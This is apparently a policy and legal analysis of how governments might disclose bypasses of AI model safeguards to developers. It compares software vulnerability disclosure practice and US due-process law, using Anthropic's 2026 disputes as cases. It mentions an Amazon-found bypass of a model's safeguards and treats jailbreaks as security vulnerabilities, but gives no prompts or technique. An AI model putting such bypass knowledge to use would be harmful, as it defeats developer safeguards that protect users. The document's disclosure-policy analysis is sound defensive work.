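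The finder starts by sending the maker a private report. Under 30111, the maker should have a single entry point, typically an email address or a web form, so that the report reaches the right team. The maker then acknowledges the report. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers who maintain free software to reply briefly and quickly, even if they have nothing to say yet, and to promise a date only if they can keep it.

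Next, the maker's engineers try to reproduce the bug. The process can end here without a fix if they can't trigger the bug, already know about it, no longer support the product, decide that the bug doesn't affect security, or trace it to another company's code, according to PlaxidityX's *ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, a summary of the previous edition. Otherwise, they look for the cause, write a fix and test it. Under 30111, they should have a target schedule and share the details only with colleagues who need them. Finally, the maker releases the fix with an advisory, a public notice of which products the bug affects, how severe it is and what users should do.

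An AI developer could handle a bypass in much the same way. ISO/IEC 29147 defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions that violates an implicit or explicit security policy. A model that breaks its developer's rules by writing attack code easily fits that definition, so the standard gives little support to AI vendors that refuse reports of bypasses.

Both standards are for vendors, however. A government agency that finds a flaw has the same role as any other reporter, and neither standard obliges it to report anything. That may change a little with the draft third edition of 30111, ISO's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, which would apply to "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities" and not only to vendors.

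### How long the maker gets

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) discloses software flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it may disclose a flaw earlier if attackers are using it, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC discloses flaws because people who find them and see no prospect of disclosure often feel they have to go public to force the maker to act. It tells makers its plans in advance and publishes their statements even when they dispute its assessment.

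Google Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown bugs in widely used software, allows more time. Under its *90+30 policy*, the software's maker has 90 days to release a fix, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the release so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the maker can release one within 14 more days. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the bug.

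In July 2025 Google Project Zero said it would publish a notice within about a week of reporting a bug, naming the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025). The notice is mainly for companies that build the maker's code into their own products and need to know that a fix is coming. The public list of these notices, *Reporting Transparency* (Google Project Zero, 2025), was still growing in November 2026. A government could likewise tell the public that it has a concern about a model and give the prompts only to the developer.

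Copying the deadlines themselves would make less sense. They work because the finder threatens to publish the flaw, which would shame a slow software maker and let users protect themselves. Publishing a model bypass would give attackers the prompts, but users would have no fix to install. A government also has a stronger threat because it can restrict the model. The useful part for a developer is the time between the private report and the penalty. People close to Anthropic say the company got 90 minutes in June 2026, whereas Google gives software makers seven days even for a bug under attack.

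Officials can fairly reply that these periods date from a time when attacks took longer to write. Writing an attack for a new bug used to take an experienced professional weeks or months, and AI models can now do it in hours, according to Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say*, which carries Reuters reporting. That is a good reason to shorten the deadlines but a poor one for skipping the private report, which takes minutes to send and starts the repair sooner.

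### Governments that keep flaws for themselves

Governments have a reason to keep software flaws secret that most finders lack, because their spies use the flaws to break into foreign computers. The United States weighs this interest against the public's in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests of the various agencies. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the rules, which favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

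When an agency learns of a new bug that isn't publicly known, it submits the bug to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies, and any agency that claims an interest has five business days to agree with the recommendation or object. If they can't agree, a board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and the Treasury, decides, by vote if necessary. If the board decides to disclose the bug, the agency should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If the board decides to keep it secret, it has to reconsider each year.

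The board weighs four sets of considerations:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the bug, how much damage they could do, and whether enough users would install a fix.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military use:** how valuable the bug is, whether agencies have alternatives, and whether disclosure would expose their sources or methods.
- **Commerce:** how industry would react on learning that the government had known.
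- **Foreign relations:** how disclosure or secrecy would affect other countries' trust.

The board can also choose something between disclosing a bug and keeping it secret, such as advising users how to protect themselves without describing the bug. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners can keep a bug out of the normal procedure, in which case the agency reports it directly to the board's chair. The rules leave out some kinds of weakness altogether, including the misuse of a device's available features.

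Critics point to cases where secrecy went badly. The NSA, for example, exploited a Windows flaw for years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of its hacking tool. Criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations. In January 2020 the agency instead told Microsoft about a major flaw in Windows 10, a decision the Washington Post called "a major shift" in its approach, according to OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* (2020). In a public report for 2023, the government said it had disclosed 39 bugs through the process but did not say how many it had kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the preference for disclosure is in practice.

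A bypass of an AI model's safeguards fits badly into this process. An agency could argue that a cleverly worded request only misuses available features, and never submit the bypass. If the board did apply its criteria, they would mostly support telling the developer. An American developer can install the fix for all its users, and attackers learn nothing from a private report. The bypass would also be of little use to US spies, who can ask the company for a version with fewer safeguards, as the NSA reportedly had with Mythos. The best reason to withhold it would be that an agency had learned of it by watching foreign hackers.

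Even if the process worked perfectly, it would give a developer only part of what Anthropic lacked. The board decides whether to tell a maker about a flaw, but it has no rules for what the government should tell a maker before acting against it. Makers have no seat on the board, don't learn that it is discussing their product and can't appeal its decisions.

### Reporting to the state

Under two newer laws, information goes mainly from the maker to the state. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report any bug that attackers are actively using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the act's other duties begin in December 2027.

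China's rule, in force since September 2021, is much broader. Makers of network products must report bugs to the industry ministry within 48 hours, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Analysts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares the reports with bodies linked to China's main civilian intelligence agency.

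By the time the European rule requires a report, attackers already know about the bug, so telling officials adds little risk. The Chinese rule gives officials a steady supply of unrepaired bugs that an intelligence agency could use.

The European act also requires national response teams to inform a product's maker without undue delay when someone else reports an actively exploited bug in it. A similar case arose in June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive took a finding about Anthropic's product to the Treasury Secretary. No American law required officials to pass it on to Anthropic. The EU duty wouldn't have covered the case either, since nobody has shown that attackers were using Amazon's technique, and the act covers online services only when they form part of a product. But the act is a precedent for requiring a state body to warn the maker but not to publish anything.

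### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Officials might still fear that sharing a flaw will lead to a leak. This happened in October 2026 with a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

PHP's maintainers had noticed signs of the problem in 2024, but they knew of no way to attack it and couldn't agree on a repair, because each option had drawbacks such as breaking existing software. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif privately showed how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), and two more reports of ways to attack it followed. The maintainers scheduled the fix for 22 October, by which time the embargo would have lasted 72 days, well beyond CERT/CC's norm but within Google's.

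The embargo broke two days early. On 20 October a consultant posted the bugs' identifying numbers on Hacker News, an online forum. He later apologised and said that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. He had revealed no technical details, but the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which relays the PHP Foundation's timeline, describes two further breaches. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The next morning Chainguard, a security company, released the patches more than six hours before the agreed time. It had received them early so that it could prepare its own packages. Attackers could then compare the old and new versions and work out what the bug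 was.

Someone outside the group may already have known about the flaws. Amazon's threat researchers found an attempt to use them against one of their decoy servers on 17 October, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), but don't know how the attacker learned of them.

The disruption was serious. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026) lists German, French, Belgian and Dutch government sites that went offline as a precaution. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins about three weeks after the fix, partly because the attack is hard to carry out on real systems.

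None of these accounts traces a leak to the maintainers, who had known the details for ten weeks. The known breaches came from a finder, a distributor and people further down the chain. Many people were told early because website owners get PHP from many distributors, and each needed time to prepare. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the rules for sharing details this way aren't legally binding and work only because participants want them to. A government that tells one AI developer about a bypass shares the details with far fewer people, and can put confidentiality terms in a contract.

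The case also gives officials a reason not to rely on private disclosure alone. The maintainers had two years' warning and stalled. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes this partly to the team's size, with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Anthropic has far more staff, but a large company can also put off a repair that would annoy its customers. A deadline in the private report would deal with that.

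### When export controls catch the people making repairs

Export controls have hindered the exchange of flaw reports before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a computer's defences, and the technology for developing it. Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text, writes for Luta Security that its broad wording inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence.

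The controls could apply to information that a maker needs to fix a flaw. A researcher might have needed a licence to send a foreign company a working attack on its own product, and the bug would have stayed open in the meantime. Moussouris and her colleagues eventually won exemptions for defensive work. The exemptions that members adopted in 2017 cover reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them.

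Lutnick's letter of 12 June 2026 had a similar defect. Under its terms, foreign engineers at Anthropic and laboratories abroad needed a licence to run Fable, even to reproduce the bypass or test a new classifier. An exemption like Wassenaar's, for people repairing the flaw behind the restriction, would have avoided this without reopening the model to the public.

### How well the comparison holds for AI models

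The case for telling the developer about a flaw first is stronger for a hosted AI model, which runs on computers its developer controls, than for most software, and weaker for a model that people download and run themselves.

| | Open-source software such as PHP | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to install the fix? | Each website owner or hosting company | The developer, once for everyone | Each user, who can refuse |
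| Who needs the details early? | The maintainers and many distributors | The developer, and any rival whose model has the same weakness | The developer, though it can repair only future versions |
| Can the maker see attacks? | Rarely | Often, in its logs | No |

Many software users stay unprotected long after a fix is released because they take time to install it. When the PHP bugs became public, 73% of installations were running versions without active support, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic avoided this delay with Fable 5 because its new classifier protected every user when the model returned. Private disclosure to the developer of a hosted model can therefore remove most of the danger before the public learns of the flaw.

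A central fix can still reveal the flaw. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* warns that when a network company starts blocking an attack across its whole network, outsiders can test which requests get through and infer the flaw. They could do the same to a new classifier. That matters little if only one company's model has the weakness, because it has already been fixed. It matters more if the technique also works on rival models, in which case officials should warn all the affected developers and agree on a common date for the fixes. Telling more developers also raises the risk of a leak like PHP's.

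Other parts of the software model carry over poorly. PHP's maintainers argued for a long time about the best repair, but a corrected version either stops the memory error or doesn't. A safeguard only lowers a bypass's success rate, so a developer and a government can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the flaw is fixed. A bypass's severity is also less stable. The PHP bugs received an official severity score of 9.2, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. That score won't fall if another language turns out to have a similar bug, whereas a bypass becomes less serious once rival models offer the same help.

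Developers can also easily repair a flaw in a hosted service without telling anyone, because users have nothing to install and so don't need an advisory. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* finds that existing institutions for handling vulnerabilities were not designed for cloud services, and that the providers operate without public accountability. If officials and a developer fix a bypass privately, outsiders can't judge whether the flaw was serious or the repair adequate. CERT/CC's practice would help. Once the fix is in place, officials could publish a short account of the flaw, without the prompts, alongside the developer's objections.

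## Does US law oblige the government to give its evidence before it restricts a model?

The customs of vulnerability disclosure are voluntary, so a developer needs a law to force the US government to hand over its evidence. The export control rules that Commerce Secretary Lutnick used in June 2026 don't require the government to do so, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the general law that makes federal agencies explain themselves. A developer would therefore have to rely on the Constitution. Courts have often held that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence before declaring it a security risk, unless the government can't safely wait. But the lawsuit over the June letter ended without a ruling, and when Anthropic challenged a different security measure in 2026, one court ruled for it and another against it.

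### The two rules behind the June letter

Lutnick relied on a regulation and a statute. The regulation is section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Paragraph (b) lets the bureau require a licence because of a risk of military intelligence use, either by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, or by writing only to the company. The regulation doesn't require the bureau to name a suspected user, describe its evidence or hear the company's side first.

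The company can then apply for a licence, but that is a poor way to contest the finding. The application must include everything the company knows about the military intelligence users or uses in question, so a developer that doesn't know whom officials have in mind can say little. The bureau also starts with a presumption of refusal.

The lack of reasons matters less for most "is informed" letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has fairly regularly sent them to American exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. A chipmaker that suddenly needs a licence for one customer can guess that the customer is the problem, and can keep selling to everyone else. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, so Anthropic could not infer the reason in the same way.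 Harvard Law Review finds that scope odd, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries.

Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Several agencies must identify these technologies together, using public and classified information. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would work, and allow a period for public comment. The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on the identified technologies, which can include "interim controls" such as telling one person that a licence is required.

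The provision on interim controls can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, the Secretary can use them only for technology that the agencies have already identified, so the public would have had a chance to comment first. On the broader reading, the Secretary can use them temporarily before the agencies have identified the technology. The wording favours the narrower reading, because the Secretary's power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires the comment period.

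Even the narrower reading would give a developer only part of what it needs. The public would comment on whether a type of technology, such as AI models with advanced hacking abilities, should need a licence, but officials wouldn't have to reveal a flaw in a particular company's product. They would have to consider what foreign models can do, which was part of Anthropic's argument in June.

### Why the usual duty to explain doesn't apply

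The Administrative Procedure Act governs how most federal agencies make decisions. Agencies must let the public comment before they issue most rules, and give brief reasons when they refuse an application. A company can ask a court to cancel a decision that is arbitrary or that ignored the required procedure. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export controls from almost all of the Act, including every provision on judicial review.

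Congress kept the right to a hearing in two kinds of case, both about penalties. A company that the department accuses of breaking an export rule gets notice of the charge and a hearing before an administrative judge. A company that only receives an "is informed" letter gets neither. Anthropic obeyed its letter. It would have had a stronger right to a hearing if it had defied the letter, but that hearing would have been about the defiance, not the bypass.

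The older Export Administration Act contained the same exemption. ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, concluded that the exemption made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", but the National Academies thought in a report that general principles of administrative law might let courts examine the department's actions in a few instances. Congress wrote a new export control statute in 2018 and kept the exemption.

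The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so a developer can still request the government's records. A request is little help in an emergency, because agencies can withhold classified material and normally have 20 working days to answer, longer than the June restriction lasted.

A developer that wants to go to court is left with two main arguments: that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and that the department violated the Constitution.

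### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

A developer that knows little about the flaw can still challenge the department's powers, because it can make that argument without seeing any evidence. Lutnick treated letting a foreigner use Fable 5 over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had told companies the opposite about remotely used software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress has also been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau didn't already have it.

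Harvard Law Review adds that a user sees only Fable's answers and never its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It expects the department to cite distillation in reply, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. But the bureau's rules weaken that reply, because they don't count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

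If a court accepted this argument, the developer could put its model back on the market, but it still wouldn't know what officials had found.

### What the department told Congress

In their letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the technical evaluations and test reports behind the decision, and to name the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators who helped prepare them. They also asked when and how officials had warned Anthropic, whether the ability that worried officials was unique to one model, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They asked whether the department had followed section 4817's process, though they cited the wrong paragraph for it. They offered a classified meeting for anything too sensitive to publish.

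The offer weakens one possible excuse for silence, since the department could have answered without revealing anything to attackers. However, the department doesn't have to answer the members' questions, and it could answer them without telling the developer anything.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, answered some questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't need to sign off on an "is informed" letter. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

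Kessler seems to be right about the regulation, which doesn't require an interagency review. His answer is less convincing for the statute Lutnick also cited, because section 4817 requires several agencies to identify the technology.

When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was CAISI's responsibility and that the government independently assesses frontier models. This general answer does not establish whether CAISI had examined Amazon's bypass before Lutnick sent the letter.

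After the hearing, other developers had little reason to expect more explanation. Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but he told another member he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

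### The lawsuit over the letter

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform.

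Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers, partly because remote use isn't an export. It also argued that Fable's output counts as "informational materials", which sanctions law protects from government control. Section 4817 partly supports that argument, because it bars the Secretary from using this power on technology that the sanctions law exempts. No judge ruled on either point. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the restriction, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

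As a customer, Legion was also in a weak position to demand the evidence, because Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic and Legion had no technical finding to respond to. A developer would have a stronger claim to it.

### What the Constitution requires

Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government can't take away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and this protects companies too. Judges decide how much process is due with a test from Mathews v. Eldridge, a Supreme Court case of 1976 about ending a man's disability payments. They weigh three things:

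- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the current procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much a better procedure would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the better procedure

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court decided that the government could stop a man's disability payments before giving him a full hearing. The government had told him why it planned to stop them and let him reply in writing. A developer therefore can't expect a full hearing before a restriction, but it can ask for a written reason and time to answer.

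Technical details matter most to the second consideration. An official who reads a transcript without knowing what other models can do may mistake ordinary output for something dangerous. If the developer has the transcript, it can check this within a day or two. The government would answer that a serious bypass could do a lot of harm in that time.

Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (2014) is the leading case on unclassified evidence. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had to notify Ralls of its action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but didn't have to show it classified evidence.

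Two other parts of the decision would help an AI developer. A statute shielded the president's order from judicial review, but the judges held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure under the Constitution. Section 4821 removes review under the Administrative Procedure Act but doesn't mention constitutional claims, so a developer could make the same argument. The judges also rejected the government's claim that Ralls had given up its rights by not asking for approval before buying. The government might make the same claim against a developer that releases a model without using the voluntary process in the June executive order.

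The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further on classified evidence in 2012. The Treasury had frozen the assets of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity it suspected of supporting terrorism. The judges let the Treasury rely on secret evidence, but held that it should have reduced the unfairness, for example by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the material. They also faulted it for telling the charity only one of its three reasons. The charity still lost on this point because the judges concluded that a fairer procedure wouldn't have changed the result.

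An official who tells a developer about a bypass but not about suspected foreign access risks the same criticism. This may have happened to Anthropic in June 2026, if the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit applied the rule on unclassified evidence again on 18 August 2026. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The judges held that, unless it had a specific reason for urgency, the government had to notify Hesai, show it the unclassified material and let it respond in writing before making the label final.

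### Anthropic's case in California

Nine days later Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, applied these cases to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began before Fable 5 existed. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered his department to label the company a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier that might sabotage military systems.

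In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated due process, among other laws. Anthropic had a protected interest because the label damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic knew that officials disliked its contract terms, but they did not warn it of the ban, and it learned the factual basis for the label only through the lawsuit.

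That basis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could switch off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic told the court that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that the model doesn't change afterwards, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government had no contrary evidence and stopped relying on Michael's warning. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had raised their concerns with the company beforehand.

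This is good evidence that disclosure can prevent technical mistakes. It could also prevent them when someone reports a bypass, since an official might not know, for example, that the developer already monitors for the technique. But Lin also found that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. If she is right, showing Michael that he was wrong might not have stopped the designation.

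The government argued that Anthropic could contest the label afterwards. Lin accepted that officials can sometimes act first, as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before they freeze it. She found no such urgency here, because the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new model and so had time to address its concerns about future versions. She also did not think secrecy explained why the government had not given its evidence first, since it had filed all of that evidence on the court's public docket.

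Lin also rejected the argument that the Pentagon's procedural mistakes were harmless. Hegseth had to determine in writing that no less drastic measure was available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. The record contained only stock phrases, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. Government lawyers pointed to Hegseth's commitment to his decision, but Lin replied that he might still have changed his mind with more complete information.

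### Anthropic's case in Washington

Hegseth had also used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers of information technology. It comes closer than export control law to requiring the government to disclose its evidence before it imposes a restriction. An agency normally has to tell the supplier that it is considering an exclusion, on what criteria and, as far as security allows, based on what information. The supplier then has 30 days to respond before the agency decides. If the head of the agency finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the supplier first, but it must give the notice and consider the response as soon as practicable afterwards.

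A supplier also has 60 days from the notice to ask the D.C. Circuit to review its exclusion (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). A company that receives an "is informed" letter has no comparable right.

Hegseth used the urgency exception. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March 2026 and that the exclusion took effect immediately. Anthropic sued on 9 March and asked for an emergency suspension two days later. The Pentagon's formal determination was dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the document only on 19 March, so it had to write its emergency request without seeing the determination.

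The judges refused the suspension in April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's purchases of AI during a war. But NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that they called the case "novel and difficult", and that one open question was what counts as urgent enough to shorten the procedure.

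On 25 September the same judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it and given it a chance to respond, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He accepted the government's fear that Claude might not act as expected, because Anthropic could train the model to follow its contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, mainly because she thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that is open about its safety limits.

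The majority also found that hearing from Anthropic earlier "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to a passage quoted in Anthropic's rehearing request and reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This is hard to reconcile with the Hesai decision five weeks earlier, in which judges of the same court refused to presume that an earlier response would have made no difference. Urgency may explain the different result, but if so, much depends on how readily judges accept an official's claim that a matter is urgent.

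On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The prediction is reasonable, but three cases are a small sample. Until the court acts, the September ruling stands.

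| Source of the duty | Does the company get notice before the government acts? | Does it get to see the evidence? | How can it object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter (section 744.22) | No | No | A licence application, which officials will presumably refuse |
| Controls on emerging technology (section 4817) | The public can comment on the technology, but interim controls may come sooner | No | In the comment period |
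| Exclusion from government purchasing (section 4713) | Yes, unless the matter is urgent | Yes, as far as security allows | In a written response, then in the D.C. Circuit |
| Constitutional due process | Usually, unless the matter is urgent | Usually, if it is unclassified | In a response to the agency, then in court |

### How far the rulings reach a model restriction

Both Anthropic rulings concern government purchasing, so a court would have to decide whether the same rules apply to Lutnick's letter, which concerned what Anthropic could sell to anyone.

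Only part of Lin's ruling would apply to export controls. Her findings that the Pentagon acted arbitrarily and skipped required steps depend on procurement law and the Administrative Procedure Act, and section 4821 exempts export controls from that act. A developer could still use her reasoning on due process.

A developer might have a stronger claim against an export restriction than against a purchasing ban, because it stands to lose more. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor", and that concern doesn't apply when the government stops private customers from buying. But courts have long held that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreign countries. The government would also argue that Lutnick barred only foreign nationals and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. Anthropic could answer that it had no practical way to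 separate the two groups.

The developer would also need to show a protected interest. Lin based her ruling on damage to Anthropic's reputation, which was easy to show because Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company in public. An "is informed" letter is private, so a developer that keeps quiet about it may have no such damage to show. Its contracts with customers might be a stronger basis, since they are a form of property, as Ralls's wind farms were. Lin didn't decide whether Anthropic's own contracts gave it a protected property interest.

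The government would have a better argument for urgency than it had in California, where the Pentagon had been negotiating with Anthropic for months, whereas anyone with a subscription could have tried a bypass of Fable 5 that same day. Lin still required a specific reason for haste, so officials would have to do more than cite "national security". Evidence that attackers already knew the technique would be a good reason, but the government hasn't published any for Amazon's bypass.

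Officials could also argue that their calls with Amodei before the letter gave Anthropic notice. Due process doesn't require a fixed format, and a phone call may be enough in an emergency. Anthropic could reply that officials never showed it their evidence and that Lutnick's letter gave a different reason. Even the more lenient D.C. Circuit relied on the Pentagon's prompt explanation of its reasons, and Lutnick gave no facts.

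Because Anthropic already had Amazon's report, a court might find, as in the Al Haramain case, that the government's failure to share the evidence did no harm. A developer without such a report would have a stronger claim.

Classification would be a poor reason to withhold the evidence from Anthropic, because the Pentagon had earlier given the company a Top Secret clearance to work on classified projects. If the NSA's assessment of the bypass was secret, officials could have shown it to cleared staff, much as the Ninth Circuit suggested for the charity's lawyer.

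The choice of court could also matter. A company can usually sue a federal agency where the company is headquartered. Anthropic is in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's more generous rules on classified evidence apply. Legion sued in Washington, where the September ruling binds trial judges.

None of these cases gives a developer the right to know what would end a restriction. The judges focused on the evidence for a decision and the chance to respond to it.

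Even a developer with a good case may get its ruling too late. Lin first blocked the supply chain label on 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, which is fast for a federal lawsuit. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a ruling at that speed would have come after it ended.

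## What must regulators disclose under product recall laws and the EU AI Act?

A company that receives an "is informed" letter may have to sue to find out why the government sent it. Makers of cars, medical devices and aircraft usually learn more, because the laws that let regulators stop their products also specify what regulators must tell them. The EU has extended part of this system to AI models. Where these laws provide for emergencies, regulators can act before the maker can respond, but must still give reasons.

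### Cars

The US Department of Transportation can order a carmaker to repair a safety defect. Section 30118 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, splits the process into an initial and a final decision. The department may make the initial decision after testing, inspecting or investigating a vehicle. It must then immediately send the maker a notice that includes "the information on which the decision is based".

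Before making a final decision, the department must let the maker argue that there is no defect, or that the defect doesn't affect safety. Other interested parties can also comment. According to FindLaw's copy of the department's rules, officials base the final decision on the investigative file and on what people submit at a public meeting. They can then order the maker to notify owners and fix the vehicles.

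Anthropic's main argument in June 2026 was that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, which is similar to claiming that a defect doesn't affect safety. A carmaker would be able to make that claim at a fixed stage in the process, after receiving the department's evidence.

Section 30118 has no faster route for emergencies, but a carmaker that decides in good faith that its vehicle has a safety defect must tell the department and the owners without waiting for an order.

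The department also has to publish a notice of its initial decision and, subject to confidentiality rules, let any interested person see the evidence. A law on AI models could copy the duty to inform the maker without requiring this public disclosure.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act faster against a dangerous medical device. Under its *Medical Device Recall Authority* rules, the FDA must first give the company a chance to consult with it, then find a "reasonable probability" (defined in the rules as more likely than not) that the device would cause serious harm or death. It can then order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The FDA decides later whether to order a recall as well.

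This threshold requires officials to make a claim that a company can dispute. In his June letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited an "unacceptable risk", which doesn't indicate how likely officials think the harm is.

The FDA's order must state the grounds for the finding, identify the device and name an employee who will take requests for review. The company normally has at least three working days to ask for a hearing. The hearing should take place within ten working days of the order. After the hearing, the FDA has 15 working days to confirm, change or cancel the order, or to extend it to a recall. If the company objects in writing instead, the FDA must answer within 15 working days and give its grounds.

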